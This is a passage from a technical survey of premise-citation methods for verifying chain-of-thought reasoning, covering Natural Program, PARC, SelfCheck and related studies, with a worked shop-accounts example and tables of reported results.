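# Premise structure in chain-of-thought reasoning: making steps cite what they depend on, recovering the links afterwards, and checking with them

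## What it means for one reasoning step to depend on another

Chain-of-thought reasoning is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. It began as a prompting technique. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes two forms of it, in which the user either shows the model an example problem with the intermediate steps written out or adds the instruction "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models, which developers train mostly by reinforcement learning to explore, doubt and correct themselves before answering, now write such text unprompted. This text is called a reasoning trace. Some traces are short solutions of a few tidy steps, while reasoning models produce long traces that include false starts. A step is the unit of a trace that a checker judges as one piece, which may be a clause,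 a sentence or a paragraph.

People check the steps because a right answer is weak evidence of right reasoning. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-3.5. The question was how much more likely a die is to show more than 3 on one roll than to show even numbers on two rolls in a row. The correct working is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The model wrote 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4, getting both probabilities wrong but the answer right.

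Anyone checking a step in a reasoning trace has to decide what else to read with it. A step usually draws on only a few of the statements before it, and those statements are its premises. The model can cite them as it writes (imposed links), or a second model, a program or a person can assign them to the finished text (recovered links). Both kinds of link take work to produce, which is worthwhile if checking with them takes less work or is more reliable than checking without them, including with a checker that takes one step at a time and ignores the links.

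### A shop's accounts

The problem below has five given statements, the last of which is the question, and a five-step solution with one mistake in it.

| No. | Statement | Premises | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | The shop sold 12 boxes at $8 each | – | given |
| #2 | It sold 5 crates at $30 each | – | given |
| #3 | Tax is 20% of takings | – | given |
| #4 | Rent is $40 | – | given |
| #5 | How much is left? | – | given |
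| #6 | Boxes bring $96 | #1 | correct |
| #7 | Crates bring $180 | #2 | native error |
| #8 | Takings are $276 | #6, #7 | accumulation error |
| #9 | Tax is $55.20 | #3, #8 | accumulation error |
| #10 | $180.80 is left | #4, #5, #8, #9 | accumulation error |

Five crates at $30 bring $150, so the correct takings are $246, the tax is $49.20 and $156.80 is left. The error in #7 makes the answer wrong by $24. The other four steps are correct given the numbers they use.

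### What counts as a premise

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, who recover premises from finished solutions, define the premises of a step $s_i$ as a set $\mathcal{P}_i$ of earlier steps that meets two conditions. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a function that returns 1 if a step can be verified from a given set of statements and 0 if it cannot. Then

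$$\mathcal{F}(s_i \mid \mathcal{P}_i) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{F}(s_i \mid \mathcal{P}_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } s_j \in \mathcal{P}_i.$$

A step's premise set is enough to verify the step, and every member is needed. For #9, the set is {#3, #8}, because #3 gives the tax rate and #8 gives the amount to be taxed. Adding #4, the rent, would leave the step verifiable, but the set would then contain a premise that isn't needed.

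"Verifiable" here has to mean that the set of premises is enough to determine whether the step is right. Statement #7 is verifiable in this sense even though it is wrong, because a checker needs only statement #2 to find the error.

More than one set of premises can satisfy both conditions. A checker that can add 96 and 180 could also verify #9 from {#3, #6, #7}, and it would need every member of that set. A further requirement rules out this second set: the step must rely on its premises *directly*. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes this explicit by counting only immediate dependencies and treating a link that skips an intermediate step as a shortcut. A link from #7 to #10 would be a shortcut, because #7 affects #10 only through the takings. The link from #8 to #10 is not a shortcut, because the final subtraction uses the takings figure itself, even though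 #8 also affects #10 through the tax.

Some steps have no premise set. If the solution had deducted a $15 delivery charge that appears nowhere in the problem, no set of earlier statements could have shown whether the charge was right. Steps that rely on common knowledge also lack a premise to cite, but this is a smaller problem. Ling and colleagues let a step use the fact that November has 30 days without citing it, and expect the verifier to reject the step if it says 29. It is also less clear whether a step should cite the question. Strictly, the arithmetic of #10 follows from #4, #8 and #9, and the question, #5, only establishes that the result is what the problem asked for. Ling and colleagues, whose models cite premises as they write, still require the last step to cite the question, and the table follows their rule.

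In practice, a model picks the premises by following a prompt, not by removing each one and testing what happens. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) prompts GPT-5 to list the steps that the next step directly relies on, which should make that step's correctness fully verifiable. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) keeps the minimality condition as an instruction, telling DeepSeek V4 Pro to choose an "inclusion-minimal" set of previous steps (one from which no step can be removed, though a different, smaller set might exist). It also warns the model not to link two steps merely because they share a topic.

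The premise graph has an arrow from each premise to every step that uses it. It is a directed acyclic graph, meaning the arrows have a direction and following them never leads back to the start. *Graph of Verification* (2025) explains that loops are excluded because a loop would let a statement's validity depend on the statement itself. The shop's graph has ten nodes and ten arrows. Its longest paths have four arrows, such as the one from #2 through #7, #8 and #9 to #10.

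The graph describes the text, and *Diagnostic Analysis* calls it an output artifact rather than a picture of the model's hidden reasoning. The same caution applies to both imposed and recovered links. A model may cite #3 and #8 for a tax figure that it reached in some other way. This matters less for checking than it might seem, because whether a step follows from its premises does not depend on how the model reached it.

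Across 1,370 graphs of short maths solutions, Mukherjee and colleagues report an average of 7.30 steps and 11.27 premise references per solution, or about one and a half premises per step. The longest chain of dependencies averages 6.02, which is most of the solution, so the graphs are close to straight lines. A checker that reads only a step's premises therefore mostly skips the step's more distant ancestors and few unrelated branches, and in solutions this short it has little to skip overall.

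### Errors a step makes and errors it inherits

A native error is a step that is itself wrong, either because it contains a miscalculation or because its premises do not support it. An accumulation error is a step that follows correctly from its premises, at least one of which is wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues define a step as correct only if it is sound in itself and all its premises are correct.

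An accumulation error therefore carries over to the steps that depend on it. Step #9 does not cite #7, and both of its premises look correct, but #8 has already inherited an error, so #9 is wrong too. A step with both kinds of error counts as a native error. If #9 had put the tax at $50, it would be a native error even though it also started from the wrong takings figure.

The distinction between native and accumulation errors is worth making because mistakes in short maths solutions often carry over into later steps. PERL, a test set that Mukherjee and colleagues built with labels from OpenAI's o1-preview model, contains 2,134 correct steps, 764 native errors (321 miscalculations and 443 logical inconsistencies) and 741 accumulation errors. These proportions partly reflect how the test set was built, since GPT-4o deliberately introduced a mistake into some of the solutions and adjusted the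 later steps to match. Still, a checker that marks every wrong number as a new mistake would lead someone to repair #8, #9 and #10 when only #7 needs it.

### Where the idea comes from

Logicians have cited premises by line number for decades. In natural deduction, the style of formal proof that Gentzen and Jaśkowski introduced in 1934, each line follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) credits a 1957 textbook by Patrick Suppes with a compact notation that keeps two records for every line. The record on the right lists the lines it uses directly, and the one on the left lists the assumptions it ultimately rests on. In the shop example, #9 would have "#3, #8" on the right and "#1, #2, #3" on the left. A premise graph stores the right-hand record, and tracing the arrows backwards recovers the left-hand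 one.

A formal proof uses a fixed list of rules, so each line can be checked mechanically against the lines it cites, but a step in a language model's trace needs a judge to decide whether it follows. Natural deduction also marks off subproofs, which are parts of an argument that hold only under a temporary assumption. The premise graph defined above does not mark them. This does no harm in the shop's accounts, but it could in a trace that supposes something in order to refute it.

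Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, applied this structure to natural language. An entailment tree starts from known facts and combines them, usually two at a time, into intermediate conclusions until it reaches the answer. Annotators built 1,840 trees for grade-school science questions, with 5,881 inference steps, taking roughly 20 minutes per question. A model then learned to write the trees as lines of text such as "sent2 & sent5 -> int1", followed by the new conclusion in words. When it received only the relevant sentences, 35% of its trees had no errors. A second version of the task added 15 to 20 distractor sentences, so the model also had to find the premises. In a strict tree each statement supports only one conclusion, but the shop's takings support both the tax and the remainder. Later papers mostly refer to graphs for this reason.

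The following year Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, restricted each inference to a selected set of premises. One module reads the context and the question and selects a few facts. A second module sees only those facts, without the question or the earlier steps, and writes what follows from them. The new statement is added to the context and the cycle repeats. The first module often made up facts when it could write its selection freely, so the experimenters had it score the existing statements and choose the most likely. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) also limited the second module to the selected facts, to keep the reasoning trace connected. On ten logic tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model using Selection-Inference did almost three times as well as the same model answering directly, and almost twice as well as with chain-of-thought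 prompting. The method both splits the work into single inferences and limits what each inference sees, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these two changes.

### Distraction as the reason to narrow the view

The same ambiguity affects checking, where there are three set-ups to compare. In whole-trace checking, a verifier (usually a language model) judges the entire trace in one call. Stepwise full-context checking makes one call per step and shows the verifier everything written before that step. Premises-only checking also makes one call per step, but shows the verifier only the step's premises. On the shop's accounts, both stepwise methods take five calls. Counting repeats, the full-context verifier reads a total of 35 earlier statements and the premises-only verifier reads 10.

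The case for the third method rests on the hypothesis that irrelevant context misleads a verifier, so a step is best judged alongside only its premises. Ling and colleagues proposed this after asking GPT-3.5-turbo whether whole traces were correct, using 50 correct and 50 faulty traces from each of six datasets. On grade-school maths, the model accepted 98% of the correct traces but caught only 4% of the faulty ones, so its overall accuracy was about chance. They conjectured that it failed because the traces contained so many statements irrelevant to any given step. Mukherjee and colleagues later adopted the hypothesis for single steps.

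Both groups cite Shi and colleagues, who made several versions of each of 100 easy maths problems by adding one irrelevant sentence. For example, a question about fairground tickets might mention how far a neighbour rides to the bus station. Of the problems that Codex and GPT-3.5 could originally solve with ordinary prompts, no more than 18% were one the model could still solve in all of its versions. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information helped. The size of the numbers in the added sentence made little difference, but how much its wording overlapped with the problem mattered.

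Those models are long out of date, but their successors still have the same weakness. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score over eleven datasets fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when they added misleading passages written to resemble the question. On competition maths the same model lost only 4.5 points, while DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 76.0 to 41.4. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points on maths problems with distractors.

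All of this evidence comes from solving problems rather than checking steps. A solver has to work out which facts to use, so a stray number can end up in the plan. The verifier of #9 is given the plan and only has to check whether 20% of 276 is 55.20, so distraction seems less of a danger. But nearly all the irrelevant text in a trace is on topic and shares names and quantities with the step, and that kind of text did the most damage in *DAGGER*. Related context can also help. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a sentence about the language of Russia steered Llama-3.1-8B towards the right kind of answer about Argentina, and an earlier step may likewise explain what a later one means by "takings".

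The coin-toss result can also be explained without distraction, since a verifier inclined to approve whatever it reads would produce the same 98% and 4%. Moving from whole-trace to premises-only checking changes both the number of steps per call and the context around each step, so an improvement could come from either. A test of the hypothesis would keep the step and the instructions fixed and vary only the context, with the verifier judging #7 once with #1 to #6 in view and once with only #2.

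## Prompting a model to cite its premises as it reasons

A verifier can judge #7 by looking only at #2 if there is already a record that #7 depends on #2. Ling and colleagues had the model record these dependencies as it wrote the solution. Their format, Natural Program, requires no training. The prompt contains one solved problem in this format (two for questions about dates) and an instruction to follow the same template.

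The solved problem for maths is about Alice, who buys five apples at half price and sells two of them to friends. It begins with an instruction to write down "all the statements and relationships in the question with labels", followed by a numbered list of the facts and the question. A second instruction asks for the answer step by step. Every step then starts with its own number and the numbers of the statements it uses, which should be the smallest set that supports it. The last step has the tag "Final Step", cites the question and gives the answer. In this format, the shop's solution would look like this:

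```
#1. The shop sold 12 boxes at $8 each.
#2. It sold 5 crates at $30 each.
#3. Tax is 20% of takings.
#4. Rent is $40.
#5. How much is left?
```

#6. (by #1) Step 1: Calculate what the boxes bring.
    12 * $8 = $96
#7. (by #2) Step 2: Calculate what the crates bring.
    5 * $30 = $180
#8. (by #6 #7) Step 3: Calculate the takings.
    $96 + $180 = $276
#9. (by #3 #8) Step 4: Calculate the tax.
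    20% * $276 = $55.20
#10. (by #4 #5 #8 #9) Final Step: Calculate what is left.
    $276 - $55.20 - $40 = $180.80
```

The citation comes before the working, so the model has to pick a step's premises before it has written the step.

### Checking a step from the lines it cites

To check #7, a program copies the text of #2 and #7 into a new prompt and asks the verifier to double-check the reasoning and end with "yes" or "no". Ling and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo both to write the solutions and to verify them. Their checking prompt includes a worked example of three checks. The grounding check traces every number to the cited statements, the reasoning check looks for errors of logic, and the calculation check redoes the arithmetic. A step that fails any of them gets a "no".

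Step #7 passes the grounding check, because 5 and $30 both appear in #2, but fails the calculation check, because 5 × 30 is 150. Steps #8, #9 and #10 pass all three checks, since each follows from the lines it cites. The method is built to find native errors and ignore accumulation errors. A trace counts as valid only if every step passes.

The 2023 tests again used 50 valid and 50 flawed traces per dataset, labeled by human annotators. The table gives the averages over the six datasets.

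| What the verifier sees | Worked examples in the checking prompt | Valid traces accepted | Flawed traces caught | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole trace | 2 | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step and everything before it | 1 | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step and its cited premises | 0 | 75% | 31% | 53% |
| One step and its cited premises | 1 | 85% | 54% | 69% |

The 17-point gain from the first row to the last combines several changes, which the middle rows help separate. The verifier reached 53% when it saw only the cited premises and no worked example, hardly better than when it checked the whole trace. With the worked example but everything earlier still in view, it reached 57%. It reached 69% only with both changes, so the full gain needed both the citations and the example.

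The example probably matters because it shows the verifier how to double-check a step, by tracing every number to a source. Without it, the verifier has only the instruction to double-check. The example may also have favoured the premises-only verifier, because it lists just three given statements and so resembles a short set of premises more than a long trace.

With the example in place, hiding the uncited statements raised average accuracy by 12 points. This is the most direct measure of distraction in these tests. Most of the gain came from accepting more valid traces (85%, up from 66%), while detection of flawed ones rose only from 48% to 54%. The date questions account for over half of the rise in acceptance. The full-context verifier accepted only 26% of their valid traces and the premises-only verifier accepted 90%, though it also caught fewer flawed ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school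 maths problems, acceptance rose from 64% to 84% and detection from 56% to 84%. Extra context therefore mainly made the verifier reject valid traces. Ling and colleagues had suspected distraction because of a different failure, in which the verifier approved nearly every trace.

Results also varied widely between tasks. With cited premises and the worked example, average accuracy was 84% on GSM8K but 51% on Last Letters, where the model joins the last letters of a list of words. Ling and colleagues suggest that Last Letters is harder because each step depends on all the earlier ones, but their sample solution makes this doubtful. Its second step cites the current word, the instruction to join the letters and the string built so far, so a longer list would add steps without adding citations to each step. The verifier also approved nearly everything on this task, however much of the reasoning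 it was given. It caught 6% of flawed traces with the cited premises, 5% with the full context and 6% with the whole trace. A simpler explanation is that the worked example teaches the verifier to check numbers and sums, which Last Letters doesn't contain.

Smaller models did worse with the same prompt. Vicuna-13B, an open model, averaged 57%. Training it on 2,000 steps that GPT-3.5-turbo had judged raised its average to 66%.

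### Discarding traces before a vote

Ling and colleagues also used the checks to choose between answers. The model writes ten solutions to a problem, and the verifier judges each step three times and takes the majority verdict. They discard any solution with an invalid step and choose the most common answer among the rest. For a problem like the shop's, with five steps per solution, this takes 150 checks.

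Repeating the checks caught few additional errors. On simple addition and subtraction problems, using ten votes per step instead of one raised the share of correct traces that the verifier accepted from 86% to 92%, but raised the share of wrong traces it caught only from 38% to 40%. Voting reduces random mistakes, but the verifier missed most of these errors every time it checked.

Requiring every step to pass also penalizes long solutions. If a verifier wrongly rejected 5% of sound steps, and its mistakes were independent, it would discard 23% of sound five-step solutions and 87% of sound forty-step ones.

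The Natural Program format did not reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it. On Last Letters, a vote over ten ordinary chain-of-thought solutions was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 93.0% for ten Natural Program solutions. Discarding the solutions that failed the check lowered the 93.0% to 92.6%, and Ling and colleagues report a similarly slight fall across their tests. They attribute this to the check removing solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, leaving that answer with fewer votes.

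Their breakdown of the GSM8K results makes it possible to test this explanation. In 91.6% of problems, the right answer and the most popular wrong one were more than two votes apart, so the check was unlikely to change the outcome. In the other 8.4%, 494 of every 1,000 solutions had the right answer. The check removed 228 of these and 205 of the other 506, which reduced the right answer's share of the votes from 49.4% to 46.9%.

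Ling and colleagues judged that, among solutions with the right answer, 76.3% of those the check removed were flawed and 78.0% of those it kept were sound. This supports their explanation. The two figures also imply that the check caught about 75% of the flawed solutions with the right answer, but it caught only 41% of the solutions with the wrong answer, all of which contained a mistake. Had it caught 75% of these too, the right answer would have received about 68% of the votes, and the filter would have helped. The wrong-answer solutions it kept therefore hurt the vote at least as much as the right-answer solutions it removed.

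### How self-written citations fail

The check may have been better at catching flawed solutions with right answers because some of their flaws were only in the citations. In an example from Ling and colleagues, it rained 0.81 inches in March (#1) and 0.35 inches less in April (#2). The model correctly calculated 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 but cited only #2. A verifier given only #2 has no source for 0.81, so it rejects the step. A full-context verifier would have had no reason to reject it, because its input would have included #1.

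Ling and colleagues count this as a reasoning error that their method was right to catch. That is fair if the aim is a solution that a reader can follow from its citations, but the method has rejected a good solution over a clerical error if the aim is a correct answer. They do not say how many of the 76.3% were errors of this kind, so the figure may overstate how often the reasoning itself was bad.

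Citing too much is harder to notice, because an unnecessary premise does not make a sound step fail. But it gives the verifier more to read, and if a model cited everything, premises-only checking would become full-context checking. Extra citations can also hide a mistake. Suppose #9 had calculated tax on the $96 from the boxes and cited #6 as well as #3 and #8. The grounding check would have found a source for the 96, so only the reasoning check could have caught that this was the wrong amount to tax.

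The prompt's instructions can encourage unnecessary citations. In *DAG-Math*, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2025) require every step except the last to be cited by a later step. They checked 50 of their reference solutions by hand and found the links correct in 49. In the other, "Lauren makes 10 baskets" cited "Lauren plays basketball with her friends", a statement the solution did not need. A model had added those links after the solution was finished, but the prompt for solving new problems contains the same rule.

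Correct citations do not help when the model has misread the question. In another example from Ling and colleagues, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and her parents give her 27 and 19 more pennies. The question is how many pennies she has now, and the intended answer is 63. The model took "pennies" to mean an amount of money, so it converted the quarters and started from 267. That step passed the check because it cites the right statement, every number in it has a source and the arithmetic is correct.

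The labelled list can hide errors in a similar way, because the model writes the list and the verifier compares each step with it rather than with the original problem. If the model had copied #2 as "5 crates at $36 each", the total of $180 in #7 would have followed from it and every step would have passed. Somebody has to check the list against the original problem separately.

The verifier also makes mistakes when the citations are fine. In one failure that Ling and colleagues print, a step about painting a house used a figure of 240 hours that was not in its premises. The verifier flagged this but still passed the step, on the grounds that the number came from another grounded number. In another, it called the figure of 120 doughnuts ungrounded even though the premises contained 10 × 12 = 120.

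### Newer models and where the citations go

Zhang and colleagues applied a similar format to more recent models and harder problems. Each step has a justification, then a list of the earlier steps it relies on, then a single conclusion. Facts from the question get their own steps, which cite nothing. The justification must name the steps it uses, so the model explains the inference before listing the premises, whereas in Natural Program the list comes first. This order might prevent some missing citations like the one in the rainfall problem, because the model can copy the list from the justification it has just written.

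The format had little effect on accuracy. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, GPT-4.1 answered 26.5% of problems correctly in the cited format and 25.7% when writing freely. The format may not have caused even this small difference, because the cited version had four solved examples in its prompt and the free version had none. Other changes to the prompt had larger effects than the format did. Using examples written by another company's model lowered the cited score to 22.7%, and reformatting the instructions gave 24.3%.

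Solutions in the cited format had far fewer steps, averaging 17.8 against 40.3. Their word counts may not have fallen by the same proportion, because each step includes a justification and a list of premises as well as its conclusion. GPT-4.1 cited about 1.2 earlier steps per step, so a verifier given only the premises would have very little to read for each step.

The models often broke the rule that every earlier step must be used in a later one. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 52.4% of the AIME problems right, but only 17.0% of its solutions were both right and free of unused steps. About two thirds of its correct solutions contained at least one step that nothing later cited. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was searching among possible approaches instead of deducing the answer. However, a step that the model used but did not cite would look the same as one it never needed.

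Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that missing citations were not the main cause. When two other models reassigned the links in GPT-4.1's solutions, only 14.7% and 11.4% of the solutions had every step in use, compared with 16.8% under GPT-4.1's own links. The researchers also read ten solutions that were complete only under GPT-4.1's links, and found its links better than the other models'. Ten solutions chosen this way are too few to settle the matter.

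For reasoning models, it also matters whether the citations are in the thinking or only in the answer the model writes afterwards. Zhang and colleagues ask for citations only in the answer and do not analyze the thinking. Turning on Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking mode raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 64.0%, and the share of solutions that were correct and had no unused steps from 17.0% to 35.9%. However, the model was now working out these solutions in its thinking, which had no citations.

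Checking such a write-up can still show whether the answer follows from the question, which may be all a user wants, but not where the thinking went wrong or whether the model reached the answer the way the write-up describes.

Getting a model to cite premises in its thinking would probably be difficult, because reasoning models follow other formatting instructions poorly there. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions, each with an instruction such as to use a certain language, avoid commas or write in JSON. The models followed the instruction 57.3% of the time when it applied to the final response and 15.6% when it applied to the thinking. None produced JSON in its thinking, although GPT-OSS-120B produced it in 75% of its final responses when asked for it. Compliance was also lower on the kinds of problem the models found harder, where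 a check would be most useful.

This evidence is indirect, because Kwon and colleagues did not ask for premise citations, and adding "(by #2)" to a step is a smaller demand than putting a whole trace into JSON. The models did follow some instructions. DeepSeek-R1, for example, always thought in the language it was told to use. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped somewhat, raising the share of instructions about its thinking that GPT-OSS-20B followed from 11% to 27%. Kwon and colleagues had to leave out closed models, including the Claude family and OpenAI's o-series, because the developers did not give users access to the full thinking. Users of such a model could not check citations in its thinking even if it wrote them.

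Training a model to cite its premises works better, at least for the write-up. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make models state what each step depends on. After this training, the reasoning model GLM-Z1-9B went from 71.8% to 89.3% correct answers on a set of logic problems. The training rewarded valid steps as well as right answers, so the improvement is not due to citation alone. The cited steps are in predicate logic, which a program can check, and they follow a passage of free-form analysis that has no citations. *LogicTrack* (2026) describes a system in which each step names the premises and earlier conclusions it uses, and a logic solver tests the step before the model writes the next one.

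## Finding the premises of a finished short solution

Most solutions contain no citations, so anyone checking one against its premises has to add the links afterwards. Mukherjee and colleagues use a language model to do this and call the result a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. Their method needs only a solution divided into steps, whereas Natural Program works only on solutions in its own format.

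### One query per step or one per pair

Mukherjee and colleagues tried two procedures. The aggregative procedure uses one query per step. The model receives the question (labelled Step 0), the solution so far and the next step, then lists that step's premises and explains why each is necessary. For #9, the tax step in the shop's accounts, it would receive the whole question, the three earlier results and "Tax is $55.20". A correct reply would name the question, which gives the tax rate, and #8, which gives the takings.

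These links are coarser than the ones in the shop's table because the whole question counts as one statement, Step 0. A link to Step 0 doesn't show whether a step used the tax rate or the rent. When Mukherjee and colleagues later test whether a step follows from its premises, they always include the full question, so the links only determine which earlier steps are included with it.

In the dyadic procedure, the model gets one query per pair of steps and decides whether the earlier step is a premise of the later one. #9 would need four queries, about the question, #6, #7 and #8, and the correct answers are yes, no, no and yes. The five-step solution takes 15 queries this way and 5 the other way, and a forty-step solution would take 820 and 40.

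Querying the model once per pair of steps produced worse links than querying it once per step. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's precision, the share of its reported premises that were true ones, fell from 89% with one query per step to 75% with one per pair on solutions with the right answer, and from 85% to 68% on those with a wrong answer. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the models often marked steps as premises when the current step depended on them only indirectly.

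The mistaken "yes" is a reasonable answer to a query about only #7 and #9, because what the crates bring does affect the tax. #7 is unnecessary only because #8, which the query leaves out, already includes it. Whether a premise is needed depends on what else is in the set, so judging pairs separately is a poor way to find a minimal set.

With one query per pair, GPT-4o's recall rose from 94% to 99% on solutions with the right answer, but fell from 95% to 79% on solutions with a planted mistake, where GPT-4o-mini's fell from 87% to 54%. Marking too many ancestors doesn't explain these drops. The models may have treated "is this a premise?" as "does this support the step?". For example, statement #2 is the premise of #7, but it doesn't support a total of $180.

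Even with the more efficient procedure, recovering the links takes about as much reading as the check they are meant to simplify. For the shop's accounts, its five queries contain 35 earlier statements, counting repeats, the same number a full-context verifier would read to check the solution.

### The PERL solutions and their labels

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how well models find premises on PERL, the test set described earlier. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH (a set of competition problems), and Orca-Math and MetaMathQA, two collections made for training models. From each source, the researchers took about 50 solutions with the right final answer and 50 with a wrong one. PERL has 607 solutions: 203 with the right answer, 214 with a wrong one, and 190 with a mistake that GPT-4o planted.

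OpenAI's o1-preview produced the reference links. It received each complete solution, while the models under test received only the part up to the step in question. Its instructions counted mathematical principles as part of Step 0, so a step that relies on a rule of algebra can cite Step 0.

Two of the researchers reviewed 71 samples, about a tenth of the data, and disputed the premise labels in 4 and the error labels in 5. With so few samples, the true rate of disputed premise labels could be from about 2% to 14%. The disputed premise labels typically included extra steps, so the reference labels probably contain slightly too many links. A model that correctly left out one of these steps would lose recall.

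### How many premises the models found

The table gives Mukherjee and colleagues' results with one query per step.

| Model | GSM8K recall | GSM8K precision | MATH recall | MATH precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 66% | 82% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98% | 81% | 97% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 67% | 60% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95% | 84% | 89% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 73% | 69% | 58% |
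| GPT-4o | 94% | 86% | 90% | 69% |

The larger models found about 90% of the premises or more, but on MATH at least a quarter of the premises they reported were not in the reference. Results on the other two collections were similar, with GPT-4o reaching 92% recall and 71% precision on Orca-Math. Mistakes in a solution made little difference. GPT-4o's recall on GSM8K was 94% or 95% on all three groups of solutions, and its precision was 89% on those with the right answer and 83% to 85% on the others. This is encouraging because the links are most useful for checking when a solution is wrong.

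The shop's accounts can illustrate 69% precision. If the question counts as one statement, the solution has nine true links. Suppose a model finds all nine but also links #6 and #7 to both the tax and the remainder. It has then reported 13 links, for a precision of 69%. But the solution has only 15 possible links, so a verifier given these premises would receive nearly everything that a full-context verifier does.

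A model that linked every step to everything before it would get perfect recall without reading the solution. Its precision on the shop's accounts would be 60%. The average PERL solution has about seven steps and eleven premises, so its precision there would be roughly 40%. Llama 3.1 8B's precision on MATH was 51%, which isn't far above that, and it also missed 18% of the true premises.

### Why missing premises count for more than extra ones

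Mukherjee and colleagues consider recall the most important measure. A verifier can still check a step when given an extra premise, but a missing premise can make it reject a sound step, as in the rainfall problem. If the links for #9 left out #8, a program that follows the links to detect accumulation errors would find no wrong premise behind #9 and would wrongly mark #9 as correct.

This is a good reason to prefer recall, but extra links can do harm too. Suppose the solution also worked out the tax on the boxes alone, which is 20% of $96. That step is correct and needs only the question and #6. If a model also linked it to #7, the program would mark it as an accumulation error because #7 is wrong.

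Low precision also means that the sets are not minimal. The larger models' sets usually contain the premises a verifier needs, but often include unnecessary ones, which weakens the case for checking a step against its premises alone. The extra premises may matter little in practice, because the larger models identified errors about as well with their own links as with o1-preview's.

The instructions may be partly responsible. Mukherjee and colleagues tell the model to explain why each premise is necessary, but don't ask for the smallest sufficient set. The GPT-5 prompt in *When the Chain Breaks* copies theirs almost word for word, adding a place for worked examples. Its stated purpose is to retrieve a "minimal set" of premises, but its instructions don't require one. The prompt in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* does require a minimal set. It also leaves the question out of the links because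 every step may use it. Running both versions of the instructions on the same solutions would show whether models follow the stricter one.

*When the Chain Breaks* also adds a filter. GPT-5 first classifies each sentence as verifiable or not, and the links connect only verifiable ones. This removes remarks such as "Let us consider this approach". It could also remove assumptions that later steps need, such as "Suppose n is even", because they make no claim to check. The researchers chose the per-step method for its 90% recall in the PARC tests. Those tests used solutions of a few steps, whereas the 13 traces in *When the Chain Breaks* average 156 sentences.

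### Redoing a step from its premises

*SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023), published two years before PARC, also recovers a step's premises, but its verifier works the step out again from them and compares the two results. Miao et al. expected this to suit language models better than checking the step directly, because the models' training data contains far more problem-solving than checking.

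SelfCheck handles each step in four separate calls. For #7, they would go like this:

1. The model describes in one sentence what the step is trying to do, here to calculate what the crates bring. It sees the step but must not copy it.
2. The model names the earlier steps and facts that the step directly follows from. The facts are the sentences of the question, each with its own number, so it can pick #2 alone.
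3. The model carries out the task from #2 without seeing #7, and gets $150.
4. The model compares its result with the original and decides whether it supports, contradicts or is not directly related to it. Here $150 contradicts $180.

Hiding the original step in the third call makes the verifier less likely to repeat the mistake. Like Ling and colleagues' check, SelfCheck would pass #8, #9 and #10.

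A failed step doesn't disqualify a solution, as it does in Ling and colleagues' method. It reduces the weight of the solution's vote. If $c$ steps are contradicted and $u$ have an unrelated result, the weight is

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\,c + 0.3u}}.$$

A solution that passes every check has a weight of 1. One contradiction lowers the weight to 0.54, while one unrelated result lowers it only to 0.85. An occasional false alarm therefore lowers the weight of a long solution less than it would if every step had to pass.

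Miao and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the check with GPT-3.5 on 100 multiple-choice maths questions from MathQA. Accuracy here is the average of the rates at which the verifier accepted correct solutions and rejected wrong ones, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge the whole solution | 55.0% |
| Judge each step, with everything before it | 57.2% |
| Judge each step, with its selected premises | 63.1% |
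| The same, with a worked example | 64.2% |
| Redo each step from its premises and compare | 66.7% |

Checking single steps instead of whole solutions added about 2 points, and limiting the context to each step's premises added about 6. This suggests the links contributed more than stepwise checking. However, the prompt changed along with the context. The premises-only prompt included instructions to look for grounding, reasoning and calculation errors, while the full-context prompt only included an instruction to consider what the step relies on. Some of the 6 points may therefore come from the better instructions. The sample of 100 questions is also small.

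The worked example came from Ling and colleagues and added only 1 point, compared with 16 in their own tests. Miao and colleagues' prompt already listed the three kinds of error, so the smaller gain fits the idea that the example mainly shows the verifier what to look for.

The weights also helped choose between answers. When GPT-3.5 wrote two solutions to a problem and only one was right, a plain vote could do no better than chance. The reported accuracies imply that SelfCheck chose the right one about 61% of the time on GSM8K, 70% on MathQA and 59% on MATH. When GPT-4 checked its own solutions, accuracy on GSM8K didn't improve (86.9% against 87.1%), but when GPT-3.5 checked them, it rose to 88.1%. Miao and colleagues suggest that two different models are less likely to make the same mistake.

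SelfCheck describes the model as extremely accurate at selecting premises, but its tests score the verdicts and final answers, not the selections. If the selection left out a fact, the model would have to redo the step without it and might well get a different result, so SelfCheck depends on recall at least as much as PARC does.

### Recovering premises outside mathematics

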